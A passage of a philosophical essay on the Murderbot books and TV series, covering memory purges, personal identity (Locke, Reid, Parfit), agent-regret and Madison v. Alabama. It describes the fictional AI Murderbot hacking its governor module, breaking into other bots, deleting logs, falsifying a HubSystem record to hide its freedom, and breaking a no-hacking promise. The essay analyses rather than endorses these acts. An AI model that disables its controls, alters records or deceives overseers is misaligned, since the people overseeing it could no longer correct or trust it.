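The argument applies to Murderbot if the purge deleted only the massacre. The SecUnit that arrived at Ganaka Pit presumably remembered its earlier contracts, and Murderbot may still remember some of them. If so, both are the same person as the SecUnit that worked on those contracts, and therefore the same person as each other. Locke could reply that the infected SecUnit was a different person, like his madman, but that reply depends on the malware, not the purge, so it would not excuse a SecUnit that had killed its clients in its right mind.

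A defender of Locke can avoid the contradiction by accepting a chain of overlapping memories in place of a direct memory. The general is then the same person as the boy because the young officer links them. This saves the theory, but forgetting an act is no longer enough to end one's responsibility for it.

Reid objects more generally that Locke confuses identity with the evidence for it. My memory of doing something is good evidence that I did it, but it doesn't make me the person who did it. Reid compares memory to testimony, which can't bring about the event it reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* explains that he thinks memory is neither necessary nor sufficient for being the same person. He adds that consciousness changes from moment to moment and stops in deep sleep, so if identity consisted in consciousness, nobody would be responsible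 for anything.

Reid's account of memory fits the purge better than Locke's. The company destroyed Murderbot's memory of the massacre, which was evidence of who had taken part, but it could not change who had taken part. Murderbot seems to see it the same way. It says "I killed them" to Mensah's team and again to ART, and it looks for other evidence. It doesn't suggest that the killings were committed by an earlier SecUnit that the company erased.

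### *Madison v. Alabama*

Even if Reid is right that a forgotten crime is still one's own, it may be wrong to punish someone who can't remember it. American judges have had to decide such a case. Vernon Madison was sentenced to death for murdering a police officer in Alabama in 1985. A series of strokes, including major ones in 2015 and 2016, left him with vascular dementia. He said he could no longer remember the killing and asked the courts to stop his execution.

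The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishments. In an earlier case, *Panetti v. Quarterman* (2007), the Supreme Court had ruled that a state may not execute a prisoner whose mental illness prevents him from reaching a "rational understanding" of why the state wants to execute him. The Court reasoned that executing such a prisoner offends humanity and has no value as retribution, because he can't grasp the community's judgment on what he did.

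In *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court's majority that this test concerns understanding, not memory, so forgetting a crime does not by itself bar an execution. She pointed out that her readers can understand the Civil War without remembering it, and that they would easily follow the story if their mother told them they had hit a classmate on their first day of school. Memory loss can still matter when combined with other impairments, for example if a prisoner soon forgets whatever he learns about his crime.

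The vote was five to three, with Justice Brett Kavanaugh taking no part, but the eight justices were much closer than that on the question of forgetting. The majority sent the case back because the state court might have wrongly assumed that only delusions, and not dementia, could meet the test. It did not decide whether Alabama could execute Madison. Justice Samuel Alito complained in his dissent that Madison's lawyer had changed his argument after the Court agreed to hear the case, but Alito also thought the original argument, about memory alone, was likely to fail.

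Murderbot would easily pass Kagan's test, because it understands what killing is and knows why people might want to punish it. But her ruling concerns what a state may do to someone after a conviction. Long before Madison's strokes, a jury had established what he did. The company purged Murderbot years before anyone asked it to testify, so the memory was missing when it was needed to establish the facts.

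The example of the first day of school also assumes that the mother is honest. Murderbot had to rely on a company with its own interests to protect and on a public record that gave the cause as "equipment failure". Before it returned to the mine, it could have fully understood and accepted a false charge of murder.

An owner could even produce the exception that Kagan allows by purging a SecUnit every time the SecUnit learned about its past. The SecUnit would then be much like a prisoner who can't retain what he learns about his crime. It might be unfit for punishment, but only because its owner kept erasing what it learned.

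### Agent-regret

Murderbot feels awful after it learns about the malware, although it was not at fault. The British philosopher Bernard Williams called this sort of feeling "agent-regret." His example is a lorry driver who, while driving carefully, hits and kills a child who has run into the road. Williams expected the driver to feel something like self-reproach, even though he had done nothing wrong. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, describes agent-regret as distress about the bad consequences of acts for which a person is causally but not morally responsible.

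Wojtowicz separates this feeling from ordinary regret and from guilt. A bystander can regret that the child died, but only the driver can regret having killed the child. Guilt is also about one's own action, but it involves fault, such as speeding or driving drunk. In Wojtowicz's view, someone who wrongly believes they were at fault feels guilt.

These distinctions fit the change in Murderbot's position quite well. Before it returned to the mine, it suspected that it had killed on purpose, and guilt was an appropriate response to that suspicion. Afterwards it knew that it was not at fault, but it had still killed people. ART can call the discovery good news because ART is in the bystander's position. However, Wojtowicz mentions accounts on which agent-regret requires thinking that one was, or might have been, at fault. On those accounts, Murderbot would have felt agent-regret mainly before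 the discovery.

The comparison with the lorry driver is weakest on control. The driver chose to drive, and only the outcome was beyond his control. Murderbot is more like a driver whose lorry a hacker steers into the child. But even that driver might lie awake over it. *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck* discusses a proposal to extend agent-regret to cases where the connection is much more remote, such as when people's country or someone they love does something terrible. If a citizen can feel something like agent-regret about a war, a SecUnit can surely feel it about killings its own body carried out.

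Murderbot's loss of memory is less of an obstacle. Agent-regret requires the thought "I did it", and a person can believe that from records. Another of Wojtowicz's examples is closer to Murderbot's situation. Firing squads often load one rifle with a dummy bullet without telling anyone which, so that each member can hope he did not fire a fatal shot. Murderbot was one of several SecUnits, and it probably doesn't know which of the dead it killed. It can't share the riflemen's hope, because it knows that it killed people, and any of the 57 might have been among them.

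Someone in this position can also decide to treat the harm as theirs to deal with. *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, a chapter that starts from Williams's ideas, distinguishes being responsible for something from taking responsibility for it. It argues that a person can become responsible, by an act of will, for something they were not responsible for before, such as their child's action or the unforeseen consequences of their own actions.

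Murderbot arguably behaves as though the massacre has left it with obligations. It hacks its new governor module so that it won't lose control again, and it frees Tlacey's ComfortUnit for the sake of the four that died, though it admits no fault by doing either.

Wojtowicz begins his paper with Adam Smith's remark that harm done without design is "a misfortune to the doer as well as to the sufferer". Smith's phrase describes Murderbot's part in the massacre better than "murder" or "equipment failure".

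### Innocent and guilty SecUnits

Murderbot could be sure of its innocence only because the mine's recordings had survived. For about four years, it could not prove its innocence, even to itself. It could tell Mensah's team that it had lost control, but a SecUnit that had killed on purpose might have said the same. Murderbot's own memory might have included the moment when something else took over. Without that memory, the team had to judge Murderbot by how it had treated them.

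A guilty SecUnit would face a different problem. Answering for a killing involves accepting punishment, but also telling the families what happened, explaining why, and admitting what was wrong with those reasons. After a purge, a SecUnit that had murdered its clients might understand its sentence well enough to satisfy Kagan, but it could do little of the rest. It also could not say with confidence that it would never kill again, because it would not know why it had killed before.

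Locke would say that after the purge, no one was left who was responsible for anything the SecUnit could no longer remember. Reid would say that the murderer still existed, though it could tell the victims' families almost nothing. The company could send a SecUnit back to work, whether innocent or guilty, with a new governor module and a few images it couldn't explain, and the SecUnit wouldn't know whether it was guilty.

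## Does it matter that Murderbot deletes other machines' memories?

Murderbot deletes memories too. In the first chapter of *Artificial Condition*, it is sneaking through a station's docks when a bot guarding an entrance pings it. Murderbot breaks through the bot's defences and deletes its record of their meeting, but explains that it "didn't hurt" the bot. In the next chapter, Murderbot is terrified that ART could strip Murderbot's own memory.

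Murderbot deleted the port bot's record of one brief meeting, while the company deleted Murderbot's memory of a massacre. But in both cases a stronger party entered a machine's memory without asking and removed something inconvenient.

### Ship and HubSystem

Murderbot also deletes memories from Ship, the small cargo transport that takes it to Milu and back. In *Exit Strategy*, as it climbs along Ship's hull to escape, it deletes the last traces of itself from Ship's memory. It has already purged the recycling logs, which could have shown that someone used the shower. "Bye, Ship," it thinks. "You were there when it counted." Earlier in the same chapter, it complains about the images that the company's purges left in its head, but it doesn't connect those purges with what it does to Ship.

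Murderbot then asks another transport to let it walk through to the dock. The transport agrees, and Murderbot deletes itself from that log as well, though the transport had not agreed to the deletion.

In "Compulsory", Murderbot falsifies a record instead of deleting one. As Slocombe and Dennis note, it makes its rescue of the miner Sekai look as if it had been ordered, which hides its disabled governor module. This may be worse than a deletion, because HubSystem now believes something untrue. Still, it is hard to feel sorry for HubSystem, which helps to punish SecUnits.

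### Murderbot's fear of ART

ART frightens Murderbot by lowering its defences for a hundred-thousandth of a second, long enough for Murderbot to see how powerful ART is. Murderbot realises that ART could push through Murderbot's "wall", the same word it used for the port bot's defences. Murderbot shuts down its feed, huddles in a chair and considers going into standby for the whole trip. ART later apologises for frightening Murderbot, who doesn't trust the apology.

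ART never touches Murderbot's memory. Murderbot had already done to the port bot, on a small scale, what it feared from ART.

Murderbot counts the company's purges among the injuries it has survived. Its claim that it "didn't hurt it" may mean only that the port bot suffered no damage or pain, which is probably true. But a purge can be an injury without being painful, and Murderbot fears that ART will erase its memory, not that ART will cause it pain.

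### Do simpler minds matter less?

The port bot and Ship may have lost less than Murderbot would because their minds are simpler. Murderbot says Ship has the brains and personality of "a heat shield generator". Most transports communicate in images and strings of data. If Ship never thinks about its past, losing its memory of a passenger may not matter to it.

Murderbot doesn't quite treat Ship like a heat shield generator, though. It says Ship is doing its best and that it doesn't want Ship hurt. One reason it won't redirect Ship to another dock is that the station might fire on Ship. As Murderbot leaves by the wrong door, Ship's drones gather round and beep "sadly". Murderbot may be imagining the sadness, but even that suggests it sees Ship as more than equipment.

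Murderbot is also a poor judge of other machines' minds. It boards ART expecting an ordinary transport and is shocked to find one "sentient enough to be mean". On Milu it meets Miki, a human-form bot, and wonders whether humans coded Miki to be childlike or petlike. SuperSummary's study guide to *Rogue Protocol* points out that Miki later defies a direct order so it can protect its human friends.

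Ordinary port bots can also do more than they seem able to. In *Fugitive Telemetry*, Murderbot fights a disguised CombatBot called Balin on Preservation Station. According to SuperSummary's *Fugitive Telemetry*, a cargo bot named JollyBaby puts its huge hand between them, and dozens of station bots gather to show they will protect humans and each other. This doesn't prove that the port bot in *Artificial Condition* had a rich inner life, but Murderbot didn't try to find out before deleting the record.

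ART could use the same argument against Murderbot. ART can plot a wormhole jump while performing several neural surgeries, so Murderbot's mind is simple by comparison. If a mind's relative simplicity were enough to justify deleting its memories, ART would have done nothing wrong by deleting Murderbot's. The argument works only if some minds are so simple that no loss of memory matters to them, and Murderbot never says how it would recognise one.

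### How much does Murderbot delete?

Murderbot treats small deletions from its own memory as routine. In *Rogue Protocol* (Wells, 2018), it breaks up a fight between passengers and deletes the cause of the quarrel as soon as it can leave the room. It may think the port bot lost something equally trivial, but the port bot, unlike Murderbot, didn't choose what to forget.

The defence is weaker in Ship's case, because Ship lost every trace of a passenger it had carried on two voyages. Murderbot's farewell suggests that those voyages mattered, at least to Murderbot.

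Even a few minutes of a machine's memory can be important. In *Fugitive Telemetry*, someone murders a man called Lutran aboard an automated transport. The transport answers Murderbot in garbled error codes. Bourke and Martini (2021) say in their review that the transport's bot pilot has been "hacked or corrupted", so the investigators can discover very little there. An intact record of a few minutes might have identified the killer.

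Murderbot's deletions are also more thorough than the company's, because a bot has no organic tissue to retain anything like the images of Ganaka Pit that trouble Murderbot. That may be kinder, but Murderbot realized from those images, and from what it knew about the purge, that something was missing, which gave it a reason to return to the mine. The port bot has no reason to investigate unless it notices a gap in its records.

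### Deleting memories to escape

Whatever the company's motives, its purge helped return Murderbot to work as property, whereas Murderbot deletes other machines' memories to avoid being destroyed or becoming someone's property again. Murderbot is in real danger when Ship docks, because 23 armed people in power suits are waiting with 47 security drones, and their intercepted messages show they are looking for a SecUnit.

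Asking Ship to keep quiet wouldn't be enough. Murderbot knows that Ship wouldn't betray it on purpose, but puts the chance of an accidental betrayal at 84 percent. SuperSummary's guide to *Rogue Protocol* adds that most bots and constructs have to obey humans, so even a friend could be forced to betray another machine. The best defence of the deletions is that someone fleeing captivity may reasonably destroy a record that would lead the pursuers to them, even if it belongs to an innocent third party.

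Necessity is a good defence only if Murderbot has no gentler option, and it sometimes does. According to a passage quoted in the blog review *Rogue Protocol* (2025), Miki won't lie in answer to a direct question, so Murderbot doesn't tell Miki that it has come to collect evidence against GrayCris. When Murderbot needs a ride, it prefers to offer a transport its media collection in exchange, because it finds it "creepy" to travel with something it has hacked into wanting it there. Even these bargains aren't fully honest, since Murderbot tells ART that it is a free bot returning to its human guardian.

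Murderbot didn't follow this preference with Ship. SuperSummary says Murderbot hacked Ship, while the blog review says it persuaded Ship that it was allowed aboard. Either way, Ship never knowingly agreed to carry a fugitive or to have its memory of one deleted.

*Rapport* (Wells, 2025), a short story about ART and its crew, gives an example of secrecy without deletion. ART returns from a cargo run with new hacking techniques and won't say who taught it. It tells Iris, a crew member, that explaining would violate a confidence. When she keeps asking, it admits that it met a rogue SecUnit. Iris is alarmed at first but ends up pleased for ART.

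Murderbot was therefore right to trust ART, but this doesn't show that it could have trusted Ship. ART can refuse to answer a question, and even ART eventually told someone, though it faced only a worried friend. Ship would have faced armed searchers.

A good purpose doesn't settle whether a purge is acceptable either, as Murderbot's reaction to being kidnapped in *Network Effect* shows. ART needs help to save itself and its captured crew, so it sends hostile raiders to kidnap Murderbot. Murderbot is furious, although it cares about ART and might well have agreed to help. SuperSummary's guide to *Network Effect* argues that ART is acting like the corporations it opposes by treating coercion as an unfortunate necessity. ART later apologises for the kidnapping and for endangering Murderbot's clients, but Ship can't receive an apology for something it no longer knows about.

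### What do the deletions hide?

The company destroyed evidence about 57 deaths, while the port bot's record would have shown only that a SecUnit had walked through a dock without permission, which harmed nobody. On Ship, Murderbot deletes traces of itself but doesn't mention deleting anything about Wilken and Gerth, the GrayCris agents who had also travelled aboard. Murderbot is hiding its own movements while taking evidence to Mensah to try to expose what GrayCris did.

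The falsified order in "Compulsory" is harder to defend, although obeying HubSystem would have left Sekai to burn to death. According to the Murderbot Wiki, Murderbot's job at the mine was to prevent theft and violence against management, and to keep workers from injuring each other in ways that would reduce productivity. It did not include saving a miner who had fallen.

After Murderbot's change, the record shows that the mine ordered its SecUnit to save a worker's life. If another miner died in the same way, an investigator could take that record as evidence that the mine had a sound rescue policy. Murderbot only wanted to hide its freedom, which an accurate record would have exposed, but it also concealed a wrong done to Sekai. The company was probably careless in much the same way when it purged Murderbot. The important difference is that Murderbot had just saved Sekai's life and was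 risking its own.

Each deletion also removes the evidence that it happened. If the port bot's mind is the kind that can be wronged, Murderbot wronged it by breaking into its memory, and deleted the evidence of that too. Murderbot, by contrast, knew that the company had purged its own memory, and could resent the purge.

### Is Murderbot simply inconsistent?

There is a strong case that Murderbot is inconsistent. It wants nobody to touch its memory, but it alters other machines' memories whenever it needs to hide. In *Artificial Condition* and *Exit Strategy*, it doesn't wonder whether the bots would mind. It could argue that it had no safe alternative, but about the port bot it says only that it did no harm.

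Murderbot's attitude toward other machines may come from habit. After years as a component of security systems, it is used to treating them as systems to connect to or get past. In Reactor, Alex Brown writes that by *Network Effect* Murderbot is learning that its view of the world was too narrow. Perhaps other bots and constructs rarely chatted with it because it rarely chatted with them.

Murderbot does not necessarily contradict itself by fearing a purge of its own memory and deleting another machine's record in an emergency. A person can value their own privacy and still read a stranger's letter to save a life, but they should recognise that they have intruded, and perhaps regret it. Murderbot shows some concern for Ship and none for the port bot. Its actions are easier to defend than its belief that they did the bots no harm.

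Murderbot treats the SecUnit called Three very differently from the machines whose memories it deletes. Murderbot's digital copy sends Three a file that adds to Three's memories, and leaves the decision to Three. This doesn't show that Murderbot has given up intruding on other systems. In *Fugitive Telemetry*, it promises Preservation Station that it won't hack non-public systems, then breaks the promise to help rescue hostages.

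### ART's hidden copy

In *Network Effect*, Murderbot experiences a deletion that it didn't carry out. Raiders contaminated by alien technology board ART, capture its crew and infect its systems. According to SuperSummary, when ART resists, they delete its active processes but miss a backup it has hidden.

Murderbot finds the ship running without ART and believes its friend is dead. Brown quotes Murderbot's description of walking around in "ART's corpse". ART has no known organic parts, so Murderbot doesn't think deleting a bot's data is always harmless. Deleting all of ART is much worse than deleting the memory of one meeting, but in both cases an intruder treats a machine's memory as something it may remove.

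While fighting the raiders, Murderbot receives a delayed message containing a video clip tagged "Eden", the false name it used while working with ART on RaviHyral. It searches the ship's storage and finds a blank partition in the food-production archives. According to SuperSummary, the video file unlocks the partition, which contains a single instruction, "In case of emergency, run." Murderbot runs the code, the systems restart, and ART returns and disables the last raider on the bridge.

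The raiders meant the deletion to be permanent, but the hidden copy made it temporary. ART had decided what to save and who could restore it. Cannonball Read's *CBR16 BINGO* (2024) describes the copy as meant for someone "trusted". The raiders' failure doesn't make them less guilty, but ART didn't have to depend on them to get its mind back.

ART had to depend on Murderbot, so it arranged the kidnapping. Someone had to know how to restore ART's backup, but the backup would have been unsafe if anyone could find it. The name "Eden" solved that problem because Murderbot would recognize it and the raiders would not. But ART's plan endangered Murderbot and its humans without their consent.

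The recovery was also incomplete, because the backup restored ART's mind but not everything the attackers had taken from it. When Murderbot and ART compare the system logs, they find interruptions that don't match ART's two known shutdowns. They conclude that the attackers removed and altered parts of ART's memory, and trace the first intrusion to a distress call from a corporate ship, which ART had answered. ART admits to Amena, Mensah's daughter, that it is not okay.

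Murderbot had no copy of its own from which to restore its memories after Ganaka Pit. It gives Ship no copy either, although the searchers might have found one hidden aboard. Even if the company had kept a copy of what it purged, Murderbot would not have had the protection ART had, because the company would have decided whether to give it back.

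## What does the television series change by wiping everything?

In the television series, the company keeps a copy of what it deletes, and Murderbot's friends steal that copy. Chris and Paul Weitz created *Murderbot* for Apple TV and adapted *All Systems Red* in ten episodes, with Alexander Skarsgård as Murderbot and Noma Dumezweni as Mensah. In the finale, "The Perimeter", the company deletes far more than the memory of one massacre, in what Telltale TV (2025) calls "a hard factory reset".

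### The plot of "The Perimeter"

Murderbot's systems fail at the end of the ninth episode, after it shields Mensah from the blast of a launching beacon. In the finale it reboots in a company workshop. According to TV Obsessive's *Murderbot S1E10 Recap* (2025), two technicians mock it when it asks about its clients, then wipe its memory and install a new governor module.

Mensah's team demands its SecUnit back. The company's representatives say the team only rented it, and offer to sell them a better one. They also ask whether anyone noticed a fault, because the SecUnit's module wasn't working and the contract required clients to report faults. Mensah tells the press about the GrayCris murders, but the reporters would rather ask about sex robots, according to TV Insider's *‘Murderbot’ Finale*.

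Meanwhile the company puts the wiped SecUnit back to work. It doesn't recognize Ratthi when they meet on the station, and it draws a weapon on him when ordered to. The company then sends it against striking workers. In front of the crowd, it sees fragments of the massacre in which 57 miners died. It stalls, the protesters beat it down, and the company decides to destroy it in a vat of acid.

Pin-Lee, the team's legal counsel, is preparing a lawsuit over the company's help to GrayCris. She gets an injunction to seize the SecUnit as evidence and arrives with it seconds before the SecUnit would have been dropped into the acid. Gizmodo's *The ‘Murderbot’ Finale Was Note-Perfect* credits the rescue to the company's agreement to sell. Both accounts can be true, because a court order could stop the destruction and the team would still have to buy the SecUnit to keep it.

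Gurathin sets out to recover Murderbot's memories. He used to spy for a corporation that kept him loyal through a drug addiction, and his former dealer, Landers, now works in data security. Gurathin presses Landers for access to the company's data, reasoning that the company would search Murderbot's memory for anything valuable before deleting it. A search for recently wiped SecUnits finds nothing, so he searches for *The Rise and Fall of Sanctuary Moon*, and the episodes lead him to Murderbot's files. Downloading them into his own augmented brain makes him ill. He later uploads them to the SecUnit, which then recognises the team.

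Mensah tells Murderbot that the team has bought its contract and plans to take it home to Preservation. That night it tells Gurathin that it needs to "check the perimeter", and he lets it go. It boards a departing transport, whose bot gives it passage in exchange for episodes of *Sanctuary Moon*.

### The ending of *All Systems Red*

The novella's ending takes only eight pages, according to *How ‘Murderbot’ Beefed up the Plot for the Season Finale* (Preston, 2025). Mensah buys Murderbot's contract and offers to act as its guardian, but Murderbot slips away on a cargo ship. The A.V. Club's *Murderbot ends on notes of melodrama and melancholy* notes that the team never loses control of the SecUnit in the book. Inverse describes the conflict over erasing its memory as "largely absent in the book".

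Wells's later books confirm that Murderbot's memories came through intact. In *Exit Strategy*, for example, it still has video from Mensah's camera.

Murderbot's departure therefore means something slightly different in the series, where it leaves people who have just saved its body and mind, whereas in the novella it leaves people who want to help it. Preston likes that this gives the human characters a larger part, but thinks it takes agency away from Murderbot and makes its decision to leave look sudden and ungrateful.

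The A.V. Club objects more to how easily the memories return, calling the upload "a plug-and-play resurrection". The complaint seems fair because in the books Murderbot must rebuild its memory slowly after a system failure and never gets back what the company purged. The finale makes deletion look worse than it does in the novella because viewers watch Murderbot disappear, but also less serious because one download reverses it.

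Both reviewers also wonder why nobody has to hack the new governor module after the upload. Perhaps Murderbot's restored memories include the method it used on the old one. The omission matters because a working module could still force Murderbot to point a weapon at Ratthi, even if it remembered who he was.

### Strikers

Wells already implies in "Compulsory" that companies use SecUnits against workers, but the Weitzes make this much more visible. In the first scene of the series, drunken factory workers abuse Murderbot, which can't fight back. A later flashback shows bored workers, many on long indentures, assembling SecUnits in a cheap factory. The company exploits these workers, and in the finale it sends a SecUnit against a strike.

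The A.V. Club calls the strike scene "genuinely horrifying". The SecUnit represents the crowd's oppressor to them, and they can't know that it is also a victim.

The scene is weaker evidence of the wipe's own effect, because the company deleted the memories and installed the module at the same time, and the module could have made the SecUnit obey without the deletion. But the wipe removed any reason the SecUnit had to hesitate over Ratthi. If it had remembered him, it might have looked for a way around the order, as Tlacey's ComfortUnit did when it asked Murderbot for help.

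TV Obsessive suggests that the 57 miners may also have been strikers whom Murderbot had orders to attack, but says the episode doesn't make this explicit. This would be a considerable change, since nobody orders the killings in the books. If the company had ordered a massacre and then deleted the memory of it, carelessness would no longer be a plausible explanation.

### Stored data and a court order

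The books leave open whether the company keeps what it purges. In the series, Gurathin's discovery proves that the company still had Murderbot's memories after wiping them from Murderbot. Gurathin guesses that it wanted to search them for anything valuable, which would fit a company that already mines its clients' data for profit.

Concealment is also a more likely motive here than after Ganaka Pit, because Murderbot has witnessed the GrayCris attacks and the company's representatives are desperate to keep them quiet. The representatives also have a more ordinary reason, which is to regain control of a SecUnit they found with a disabled governor module. The technicians who carry out the wipe treat it as routine.

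Pin-Lee's injunction protects the SecUnit without requiring anyone to accept that it is a person. That is probably why it works, since the Corporation Rim treats constructs as property and property can be evidence. But the protection is limited, because a court has no reason to care what happens to evidence after the trial. The order also came after the wipe, when the SecUnit had already forgotten everything it had witnessed. It could testify again only after Gurathin returned its memories, which he had obtained without the court's help.

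### Flashbacks and the favourite serial

Long before the finale, the series shows that Murderbot remembers part of the massacre. In *Review of Murderbot* (SFRA Review), Brett (2026) describes how this begins. After a creature attacks Bharadwaj and Arada, Murderbot calms Arada with lines from *Sanctuary Moon*: "Stay calm. It'll be okay. You have my word." At the end of the episode, it recites the same lines to itself while repairing itself and reliving horrific memories.

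Brett, who discloses that he is a friend of Wells and the archivist of her papers, considers this a major step in Murderbot's development because it faces its own vulnerability and soothes itself. Amritesh, in a review for Strange Horizons, considers the serial peripheral to the novella's plot but essential to the show's. When Mensah has a panic attack, Murderbot starts to tell her about "something that works for me" and plays a scene in which a character teaches synchronised breathing. Mensah breathes along and recovers.

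These scenes may help explain why the wiped SecUnit collapses in front of the strikers. If the series follows the books, the images of the massacre survived in its brain tissue, where a purge can't reach them. The serial was in its data storage, and the company took the episodes with the rest of its data. The SecUnit therefore had the flashback without the lines that used to get it through one. The finale doesn't include this explanation, and the order to attack a crowd might have been enough to stop it anyway.

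It is harder to explain why Murderbot's memory of the massacre survived the wipe when its memories of the survey team did not. Preston suggests that some experiences ingrain themselves more deeply than others. But in the fourth episode Murderbot shot itself so that it wouldn't kill the team, and one might expect the tissue to keep some trace of that. Perhaps such images would have surfaced later if the company had let the SecUnit live long enough.

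The series also brings forward Murderbot's doubt about its guilt. Theme Ontology's *Foreign Object*, an entry on the eighth episode, describes Murderbot connecting to Gurathin's data port to switch off his pain during surgery. Through the connection, Gurathin learns its private name and the figure of 57 deaths, and he tells the others. In the novella, Murderbot says it killed its clients, but on television it says it isn't sure whether it did and agrees that it could be defective and dangerous.

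In the same episode, a *Sanctuary Moon* storyline also involves a memory wipe. A Navigation Bot assures a ship's crew that she can't endanger them, then dooms them because they wiped her memories of a former lover. Her revenge is the kind of behaviour that humans in the series fear from SecUnits. Two episodes later, the company wipes Murderbot and orders it to attack people, but it can't bring itself to fight.

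### Is the restored SecUnit the one that the company wiped?

A central question of the finale, according to Theme Ontology's *The Perimeter*, is whether Murderbot could ever be the same "person" after the wipe. The British philosopher Derek Parfit developed a detailed way to answer such questions in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He starts from a view like Locke's, which connects a person to their past self through memory, and adds other connections. I am also connected to my past self if I carry out its intentions or keep its beliefs, desires and character.

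Parfit calls these direct links *psychological connectedness*, which comes in degrees. Connectedness is strong if the number of links over a day is at least half the number that hold over a day in the life of nearly every actual person. *Psychological continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. An old woman may remember nothing of being five, but a chain of links from one day to the next still joins her to the child.

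The wipe breaks the chain of psychological links. The SecUnit that faces the strikers doesn't remember the team and has lost Murderbot's serials and, as Preston observes, its personality. It can still speak and use weapons, but so can other SecUnits, and Parfit gives more weight to distinctive links. Its most distinctive remaining link is the memory of the massacre. Nobody could count the links exactly, but they seem to fall well short of the half that Parfit requires. By his standard, the SecUnit at the strike is not Murderbot, even though it has Murderbot's body.

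The upload restores most of the links at once, but by an unusual route, through the company's storage and another person's brain. Parfit distinguishes three versions of the psychological view by what may cause the continuity. The narrow version requires the normal cause, the wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the widest accepts any cause. He argues that the choice between them matters little, because people have reason to care about the continuity itself rather than its cause.

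Parfit's best-known example is a teletransporter that records the state of every cell in a traveller's body, destroys the body and builds an exact replica on Mars. He thinks this is about as good as ordinary survival. Many people disagree because they think a replica is someone else. Their objection doesn't apply to Murderbot, whose memories return to its own body and brain tissue. Readers can therefore accept that Murderbot is back whether they identify a person with a body or with a mind.

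The restoration may not be perfect. Gurathin warns that pieces of code might go missing, and Gizmodo describes Murderbot as changed afterwards, with a vacant, almost frightened look. A few gaps would not break psychological continuity, since people forget things every day. Murderbot may also look frightened because it has just woken up among people who tell it its old job is over.

Digital memories create another difficulty because they can be copied into more than one SecUnit. Suppose the company had kept its copy and loaded it into a second SecUnit. Both SecUnits would be continuous with Murderbot, but they could not both be identical with it, because they would be two individuals. Parfit deals with such cases by counting continuity as identity only when it does not branch. He then argues that identity is not what matters. On this view, Murderbot would have in each successor nearly everything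 it has reason to want from survival.

Gurathin carries Murderbot's memories for a while, but he is not a successor of this kind because he keeps his own character, plans and past. At most he has what Parfit calls quasi-memories, which are like memories except that the experiences may have been someone else's.

### Restoration by other people

The upload's effect on the SecUnit that existed between the wipe and the restoration is less clear. If having the same body makes someone the same person, this was Murderbot with severe amnesia, which Gurathin cured. If being the same person depends on psychological continuity, it was closer to a new person, who in its short life took orders, was beaten and approached an acid vat. That new person lives on as part of Murderbot if the upload added Murderbot's memories to its own, but if the upload replaced them, Murderbot's friends also carried out a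 wipe, though a smaller one.

Parfit would say that once we know which links to Murderbot survived, there is no further fact about whether this SecUnit was Murderbot. But how others should treat it doesn't depend on whether it was Murderbot. If it could suffer, dissolving it in acid would have wronged it, even if Murderbot no longer existed.

Nobody asks the SecUnit whether it wants another mind's memories, and its governor module would hardly have let it answer freely. The team must rely on what Murderbot would have wanted before the wipe. Unlike ART in *Network Effect*, which chose who could restore it, Murderbot made no arrangement with Gurathin in the series. He had already exposed its private name, and he had to take all its memories into his head to save them. Still, Murderbot had risked its life for the team and guarded its independence from the company, so they had good reason to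 think it would agree.

Writing in Strange Horizons before any second season, Amritesh argues that autonomy in practice depends on other people. Amritesh contrasts hacked freedom, which Murderbot must defend every moment, with freedom that others take for granted. The finale supports this argument, because the company ends Murderbot's hacked freedom with one new module and Murderbot can do nothing about it alone.

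Amritesh also claims that personhood is "recognition from those who benefit most from denying it". This describes legal status better than it describes Murderbot. Murderbot is a person although the company never recognises it as one, even when giving it up.

The team helps Murderbot, but soon they too are making decisions for it. They dismiss its requests for its armour, and Mensah tells it that she will be its legal guardian. The A.V. Club notes that, although they are happy, none of them calls it by the name it chose. The upload restores the preferences Murderbot needs to reject their plan.

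In TheWrap's *‘Murderbot’ Showrunners Aimed for ‘Undercutting Sentimentality’ in Season 1 Finale Departure*, Paul Weitz said that he and his brother Chris kept Wells's ending for its idea that "personhood is not reducible", meaning that people should not be reduced to what others want them to be. Chris Weitz told TV Insider that Murderbot leaves because it wants to understand itself and discover what led it to this point.

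In these interviews, the Weitz brothers explain the departure and Gurathin's larger role, but not why they added the wipe. Wells's reported comment is also about Gurathin. The brothers asked her whether they could give him a history of addiction, based partly on the life of the actor David Dastmalchian, and she thought it was fine.

### The second season

Apple (2025) renewed the series the day before it released the finale. Walton (2026), in *AppleTV Sci-fi Hit Announces Production on Season 2*, reports that Apple announced the start of production on 21 August 2026. Steve Buscemi, who has joined the cast, had finished filming his scenes by early November. He expects the new episodes next summer, according to gram.pl's *Hitowy serial science fiction od Apple TV z terminem premiery drugiego sezonu* (2026), but Apple has not announced a date.

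Paul Weitz has said that the scripts draw on the second, third and fourth books. Eddy (2026), in *The Cast of ‘Murderbot’ Season 2 Is Ridiculously Stacked*, expects Murderbot to return to the mine where the massacre happened, as it does in *Artificial Condition*. In the book, it has to learn the truth from recordings that the company didn't control. The series could instead let it recover its own memory of the massacre, because the company in the series keeps at least some of what it wipes and may still have that memory.
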